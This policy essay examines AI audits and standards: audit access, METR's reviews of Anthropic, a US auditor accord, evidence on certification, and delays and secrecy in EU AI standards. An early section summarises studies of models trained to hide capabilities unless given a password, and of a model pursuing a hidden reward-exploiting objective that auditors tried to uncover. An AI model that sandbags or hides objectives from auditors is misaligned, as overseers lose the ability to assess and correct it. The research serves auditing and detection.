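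### What outputs alone can't show

An evaluator with ordinary access types in questions and reads the answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this is not enough for a rigorous audit. Evaluators who can inspect a model's internal calculations or train it further can attack it more effectively and look for causes of bad behaviour. Also being able to read the training data and the developer's own test results helps them decide where to look.

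Experiments support the argument. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. An evaluator without the password would have concluded that the models lacked it. Further training on a few good examples often restored the ability.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could discover a model's hidden aim. They trained the model to exploit known quirks of the software that scored its answers. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where chocolate didn't belong because it had learned that the software gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Four teams then looked for the aim without knowing what it was. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data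 found it, while the team that could only talk to the model did not. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, and the researchers had planted the aim themselves. Still, an evaluator who can see only a model's outputs should probably say less about its aims than about its test scores.

Better access doesn't help the public much if the evaluator can't publish what it saw. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* is METR's review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. The reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried to mark where their conclusions relied on this material.

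By November, METR was looking at more sensitive evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It noted that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

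The redactions may well be justified, but they prevent outsiders from repeating the analysis. Two competent evaluators might draw different conclusions from ambiguous evidence, and readers can't judge which is more reasonable without seeing that evidence. A second evaluator with the same access could analyse it independently and check whether they reach the same conclusions, without publishing any secrets.

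### What will the new American auditors audit?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
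- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed

The accord had no deadlines, but on 3 December the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to set minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to hold the board committee's compliance review by the same date, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments are voluntary and that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

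The companies will therefore hire auditors at least a month before the minimum standards are due. Auditors need criteria to compare the evidence with, and the announced commitments don't supply common ones, so the most obvious candidates are each company's own controls. Suppose one company requires its filter to stop 99% of test attacks, and another requires only that staff review its filter's logs every week. Both could meet their own requirements and receive favourable reports, even if the second company's filter stopped half as many attacks.

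ISO/IEC 42001 would give auditors common criteria for how a company runs its AI work, but it sets no threshold that a model must meet. The companies' frontier safety frameworks contain thresholds, though each company wrote its own. The INCITS project, an American standard for frontier AI risk management, would fit best, but it isn't finished.

The accord also doesn't specify who may be an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't set out what qualifications auditors need, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm might help to design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree to a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships and explain what they left out. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by another auditor, adds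 that without rules, careless auditors can undercut careful ones. The gap is real, although both writers work for firms that would profit from such rules.

Desai gives one example of how criteria might develop. The American accountants' body AICPA and a company called AIUC have combined SOC 2, an established examination of a firm's internal controls, with a certification for AI agents that includes quarterly technical tests. This audit examines the product more directly than ISO/IEC 42001 does. However, it was designed for agents that businesses use, and a company could pass it without showing that its model can't help someone make a biological weapon.

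Some states may eventually require more. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, expects auditors of frontier models to work like accounting firms, checking safety procedures and compliance with the law. However, accountants check company accounts against detailed common rules, which frontier AI does not yet have.

### Do certified companies do less harm?

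Certification to older management standards has existed long enough for researchers to study its effects. The main difficulty is that companies choose whether to apply. If certified factories have fewer injuries, the standard may have made them safer, or they may have applied because they were already safe and expected to pass easily.

The most relevant safety study is *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024), which examines OHSAS 18001, the predecessor of the workplace health and safety standard ISO 45001. It used confidential US government records of workplace injuries to compare certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones over time. The study found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries, and that certification then reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%.

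*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compares firms certified to ISO 9001 with matched uncertified firms in a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. The certified firms were more likely to survive and grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of their injuries did not. Since ISO 9001 is a quality standard, these results suggest that companies mainly improve what a standard requires them to manage.

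The evidence on ISO 14001, the environmental standard, is mixed. In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities and found that certified facilities cut their emissions faster than the others. They used a statistical model to account for some facilities being more likely to join. Barla (2007) studied 37 pulp and paper mills in Quebec and found that one measure of water pollution fell after certification but others did not.

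A promise without outside checks may achieve less. In the 1990s, members of the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme promised to improve their environmental performance, but the programme required no outside verification and had no real penalties. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members improved more slowly than other chemical companies. One explanation is that poor performers joined to benefit from the programme's reputation.

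These results are some reason to think ISO/IEC 42001 could help. But a management system is likely to do less when the company gets little feedback about harm. A factory manager can count injuries to see whether a new procedure works, while the pharmacy chain may never hear about the customer who bled.

### When the auditor's client is the company

The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, that were legally required to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a different system. They assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second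 year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment shows that an outside audit can be nearly worthless when the auditor depends on the company, and that better rules can fix much of the problem. It changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the central fund.

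The AI companies could copy most of this design. They could pay into a fund, and a body they don't control could assign evaluators and have a second team repeat some tests. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. The idea was inspired by FINRA, which American brokers fund and a government agency oversees. Random assignment would be harder with only a handful of qualified evaluators, and the Gujarat auditors had a legal limit to measure against.

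### Measuring the effect of an AI standard

*A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a contractor's report published by NIST as NIST GCR 26-069, proposes a way to find out whether AI standards work. The people involved first write down what a standard is supposed to achieve and how: the inputs, the activities, the resulting document, the changes they expect in companies' behaviour and the final goal. If the standard then fails, they can see at which step. For example, few companies may have heard of it, or many may have adopted it but it didn't suit their work.

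They then have to estimate what would have happened without the standard, which Lane calls the counterfactual. For instance, suppose some pharmacy chains obtain a certificate, and researchers measure dangerous answers per 1,000 questions before and after. (The figures are invented.)

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified chains | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| Other chains | 7 | 6 | −1 |

After certification, the certified chains have half as many dangerous answers as the others. But they were better to begin with, and all the chains improved, perhaps because their suppliers installed a better model. Lane recommends comparing the changes, a method called difference in differences. Here, the effect of certification is

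(3 − 5) − (6 − 7) = −1,

or one dangerous answer fewer per 1,000. Without certification, the certified chains would have had about four instead of three, so the certificate reduced dangerous answers by a quarter.

This works only if both groups would have improved by the same amount without certification. If the certified chains had already planned to hire more pharmacists, the calculation would wrongly attribute the resulting improvement to certification. Researchers could avoid this problem by offering free audits to a randomly chosen half of the interested chains, and to the rest a year later. Lane notes that randomised trials can be extremely expensive, while studies using existing data can be cheap.

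For AI, the existing data are poor. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% drop in serious injuries, researchers would need about 380 injuries in total. If each uncertified chain causes 0.1 serious injuries a year, they would have to follow about 4,300 chains for a year. Counting dangerous answers is more realistic, but pharmacists would have to mark about 110,000 answers in the second round of measurement alone, which would take roughly 3,600 hours.

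Lane describes the literature on the effects of standards for emerging technologies as scarce or nonexistent, and reports that nobody had applied the proposed approach to AI standards, or to standards generally. The studies of ISO 9001 and related standards are narrower because they compare companies that adopted a standard with companies that didn't. Lane also asks whether writing the standard was worthwhile, including its effects on innovation and trust, and works through an example about matching records from different databases. Researchers can count the errors in that example, but such errors are very different from injuries or biological weapons.

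The American auditors will be hard to evaluate in this way. All six companies are due to hire them by the same date, so researchers can't compare early and late starters. The developers that didn't sign are a poor comparison group because they are few and differ in many other ways. The companies could still make a before-and-after comparison possible by recording now, in the same format, how often their controls fail.

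## Why do AI standards arrive late, and who writes them?

American AI companies are hiring auditors before anyone has written common criteria for the audits, and European makers of recruitment software still have no cited standard for risk analysis. Committees are working on both, but slowly, partly because many people have to agree on each text and partly because AI standards raise scientific and moral questions that more meetings can't settle. In Europe, the delay grew so long that lawmakers postponed the law.

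### From proposal to review

ISO tells newcomers to expect about three years between the first proposal and publication. An international standard usually goes through these steps, and the European route is similar:

| Step | What happens | Usual length |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National standards bodies vote on whether to start the project | 12 weeks |
| Drafting | Experts write the text, and the national bodies comment on it | One to two years |
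| Enquiry | The national bodies vote on the complete draft and send comments | 12 weeks |
| Final vote | They accept or reject the revised text | 8 weeks |
| Publication | Editors prepare the text for sale | A few weeks |
| Review | The national bodies decide whether to keep, revise or withdraw the standard | At least every five years |

The three ballots take 32 weeks in total, only about a fifth of the three years. Experts, most of whom have other jobs, spend much of the rest writing, waiting for the next meeting and answering comments.

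Consensus means that no important group still firmly opposes a major part of the text, even if not everyone agrees with it. In ISO, a draft also needs the support of two-thirds of the participating national bodies that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it.

This favours flexible wording. Suppose a committee is discussing how much worse a CV-scoring tool may treat people with gaps between jobs. One delegation wants a limit of one percentage point, another wants the American 80% rule, and a third thinks the limit should depend on the job. They could argue for a year, or get the standard published by agreeing that each company "shall set criteria", which leaves each company to choose its own limit.

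New AI models arrive every few months, according to AI Frontiers. If a developer releases one every four months, nine will come out while the committee writes its standard and another 15 before the first review is due. This is a bigger problem for a list of test prompts, which will probably be out of date after nine models, than for a definition of residual risk, which can easily remain valid for longer.

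### How Europe missed its dates

European standards for EU laws go through an extra stage before anyone starts writing them. According to *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, the Commission consults interested groups on a draft request for the standards, and the member states approve the revised version. Once the standards bodies accept the request, their committees start writing.

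The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's researchers keep up to date, records most of what followed:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI |
| 12 July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act |
| April 2025 | The standards bodies miss the first deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request and allows until August |
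| August 2025 | The standards bodies miss the second deadline |
| October 2025 | They adopt an accelerated procedure |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones the high-risk duties |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites the first standard, on quality management |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for uses such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in regulated products |

The Commission made its request almost 14 months before the EU published the Act, so the committee, JTC 21, began writing standards for a law that could still change. After publication, the committee had about nine months until the first deadline.

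The drafts also needed a lot of work. About a dozen officials reviewed all of them in February 2025, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman a year later. They found problems with the level of detail in the requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Under their checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible. The kettle standard would meet these sensible demands fairly easily, but they are much harder to meet for risks to fundamental rights, and the draft on risk management still lets each provider set its own limits.

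More time may not solve that problem. Tartaro argues in the doctoral thesis *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation for AI Regulation* that technical standards cannot supply the means to meet requirements that are vague and open to dispute. A committee can specify how to measure the gap between two groups' pass rates, but engineers have no special authority to decide how large a gap is fair.

In mid-October 2025, the technical boards of CEN-CENELEC tried to save time by having JTC 21 form a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided that if national members backed a draft at the enquiry stage and the final vote was skipped, the committee would deal with their comments in the next version. CEN-CENELEC called these measures exceptional and temporary, and aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. The risk management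 standard is planned for 30 March 2027, which would miss that target.

The EU then changed the law. When the European Commission proposed the change, it cited the missing standards as well as delays in appointing national authorities and the bodies that assess conformity. The EU adopted the amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, on 8 July 2026 and published it on 24 July. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for recruitment tools would have begun. Companies could take the next deadline less seriously, because those that had prepared for August spent money earlier than they needed to and those that had bet on a delay were right.

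The Commission cited the quality management standard about 11 weeks after its publication. If the risk management standard takes as long, the Commission will cite it in mid-June 2027. Under the new dates, the company with the CV tool would then have about five and a half months to apply it.

The European Parliament notes that the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. The Commission instead points developers to the code of practice. Experts wrote that code in less than a year, but following it doesn't give developers the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

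### Who sits on the committee?

National standards bodies appoint most of the experts on JTC 21, and only the national members vote on the final text. Other groups can take part in the discussions. EU law gives a special role to four organisations representing small businesses (SBS), consumers (ANEC), the environment (ECOS) and workers (ETUC).

Two counts of the committee's members seem to contradict each other. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, a summary of a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, says that 55% of 143 members represented companies or consultancies, while 23 members came from universities and 13 from civil society. But the European Commission cites a 2025 survey by the committee's inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

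Both could be roughly right. In the Observatory's count, about 79 people represented companies or consultancies and 64 did not. If each of the 64 belonged to one of the survey's four groups, counting eight self-employed consultants as "independents" would give those groups a majority. The survey may also have reached different people. Outsiders can't easily check, because the results are on a platform that requires a login.

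The Commission has no official figures. The platform lists which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, so an academic and a software company's lobbyist from the same country could look identical.

Head counts are only a rough guide to influence, because one expert who attends every meeting and brings drafted text can easily have more effect than five who only read the minutes. SBS chairs the working group that is writing the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads the inclusiveness group, and ANEC has experts in every working group. ECOS seems to follow the work on AI without taking an active part in technical discussions.

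The main cost of helping to write a standard is the expert's time. An expert who spends half a day a week on one working group for three years gives up about 70 working days, or €35,000 at an illustrative rate of €500 a day. A large AI company can easily justify this if the standard affects a product it sells across Europe. A small charity gets no financial return, because the benefits of its work go to other people.

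EU grants reduce this imbalance. On average, the Commission gives SBS €1.65 million a year, ANEC €1.37 million, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000. The total of about €4.2 million covers all their work on standards, not only AI. A Commission evaluation found that EU funding offsets most of what these organisations spend on taking part in standardisation. They still have trouble with the length of the process, the cost of participation, the way standards bodies are run and a shortage of people with the right skills.

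The Commission defends industry's large role by arguing that companies have much of the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. That is a good reason to include companies, but a less persuasive one for leaving their employees' affiliations out of the public record.

### Closed meetings and the Ombudsman

Anyone can buy the enquiry draft of the risk management standard, but earlier drafts are harder to obtain. Under CEN-CENELEC's rules, working documents should stay within the organisations involved. Its code of conduct also bars participants from revealing who said what in meetings unless the person agrees or it appears in the official minutes, which aren't public. A journalist may therefore be unable to find out why a requirement disappeared between two drafts.

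Confidentiality has some advantages. An engineer may speak more openly about a product's weaknesses if competitors and reporters can't quote the remark. Standards bodies also earn money by selling their texts, and free drafts could reduce sales. But unlike most private standards, these AI standards determine what counts as compliance with a law that protects fundamental rights.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests on the committee. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, which cites two rulings by the EU's Court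 of Justice. The court held in 2016 that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring", and in 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

The Commission told the Observatory that it wasn't responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. In a later reply to the Ombudsman, in February 2026, it accepted responsibility for issuing the request, monitoring the work and checking the result. Seven of its officials were registered as observers and advisers on JTC 21, though they don't write the standards.

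It still opposed opening up the drafting. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, so the public has no overriding interest in seeing the drafts and minutes. In practice, people gain the right to see a standard when it is too late to change that version. The European Ombudsman's April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, notes that the court had not ruled on access to agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

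The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It argued that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest, but the committee could keep those experts and publish their employers' names.

On 25 November, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of their standards before approving them. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make their procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. The Commission had not publicly replied to these by early December, less than two weeks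 later.

### Starting with a better draft

In the United States, NIST is trying to save the committees time by writing zero drafts, early texts that it hands over to a standards body. It announced the project in March 2025. For each subject, NIST publishes a short concept paper and collects comments before it writes a full draft. Submissions become part of the public record, and anyone can email a suggestion, so a pharmacist who has been marking a chatbot's answers can contribute without joining a committee.

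The draft on testing, NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025), is only an outline, and a year later NIST's project page still had nothing more complete. The proposed standard would first define its terms. "Evaluation" is the broad term, while "testing" means measuring something by a specified, repeatable procedure. Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its actual use. The pharmacy's filter might pass verification by catching 95% of the questions on an agreed list, as its contract requires, but fail validation because customers mostly type brand names that aren't on the list.

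NIST leaves specific test methods out of the main text of the standard because they are changing too quickly, and plans to summarise many of them in an appendix. This makes the standard less likely to go out of date, but two laboratories that followed it could test the same chatbot in different ways.

The other draft is further along. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes the version that NIST released in July, which offers templates for describing datasets and models consistently. Comments closed on 16 September. A pharmacy chain could use such a template to compare two suppliers' models item by item, including which languages each supplier had tested. Suppliers could still leave out awkward results unless the final standard, a contract or a law required disclosure.

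It isn't clear that Zero Drafts will save time overall. NIST took 16 months to release its first full draft. If it submits the final version in January 2027, and this preparation halves the usual three-year development time, the standard would appear in mid-2028. That would be 40 months after the project began, slightly longer than the ordinary route takes. NIST also gives up control when it submits a draft. The testing draft will go to INCITS/AI, the American committee that sends proposals to the international AI committee, SC 42. Either committee could decline it, and SC 42 could rewrite it. For now, the project's clearest benefit is wider participation.

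Choosing the right subjects could help more than writing faster. ANSI's *ASCET Report Explores the Current Landscape of AI Standards* (2026) summarises a survey of existing AI standards by ASCET, a centre set up under an agreement between NIST and the standards body ASTM International. The survey found standards missing, inadequate or fragmented in three areas:

- bias in AI systems
- the origin and history of data
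- how people interpret AI outputs and respond to them

The third gap affects many safeguards that companies rely on. The pharmacy assumes that its pharmacists catch dangerous answers, and the CV company assumes that recruiters reinstate most of the rejected women. Without a common way to measure how well people do such checks, each company has to design its own study or guess.

ASCET recommends a more agile approach to writing standards, priorities for each sector, and work on interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs). Its partners include several organisations that write standards and so have an interest in finding that more are needed, but the three gaps these recommendations address are plausible.

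### What skipping a vote saves

Skipping the final European ballot might save about six months. The ballot itself takes about eight weeks, and skipping it also lets the committee postpone the revisions that normally come before it. But national bodies then cannot check, before the standard takes effect, whether the committee dealt with their comments.

Suppose several countries support the draft on risk management but point out that it doesn't explain how to combine many small harms to the same people. Under the ordinary procedure, the committee could fix this before the countries vote on the new text, but the accelerated procedure lets it publish the draft with the gap and return to it later. If the Commission cites that version, companies that follow it get the presumption of conformity despite the gap. A country that supports the draft but wants the gap fixed might therefore do better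 to vote against it, since enough votes against it would stop the committee from using the accelerated procedure.

The shortcut is less drastic than it sounds, because the same national members already vote at the enquiry and the Commission can still refuse to cite a bad standard. ISO also lets committees skip the last ballot, but only if they make no technical changes after the enquiry.

Delay has victims too. In the earlier example, the CV tool unfairly rejected 360 women a year before the company fixed it. Suppose companies fix such tools only when a standard tells them how. A rushed standard cuts the number to 90 a year, while a better one, six months later, cuts it to 18. After *t* years, the rushed standard has led to 90*t* rejections and the better one to

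360 × 0.5 + 18 × (*t* − 0.5) = 171 + 18*t*.

The two are equal after about 2.4 years. If the committee corrects the rushed version before then, fewer women lose out than if everyone had waited. CEN-CENELEC says JTC 21 will start work on the next versions immediately after publication, but the committee has already missed two deadlines. A public date for the corrected version would make the shortcut easier to defend.

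The calculation leaves out whether people accept the result. KAN (2025), a German body that represents occupational safety in standards work, considers transparency, broad participation and consensus indispensable to the European system. Companies that lose a dispute over a standard, or applicants rejected by a tool that complies with it, have more reason to accept the rules if they can see who wrote them and what the objections were.

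Leaving the drafting to a small group may be a bigger sacrifice than giving up the vote. The wider working groups receive the text after it is drafted, for information and final comments. By that stage, a trade union or consumer group can probably change a sentence but will struggle to change the approach. Some loss of influence may be unavoidable if standards are to be written quickly, but speed doesn't justify keeping the experts' employers secret, because publishing a list of them would take very little time.
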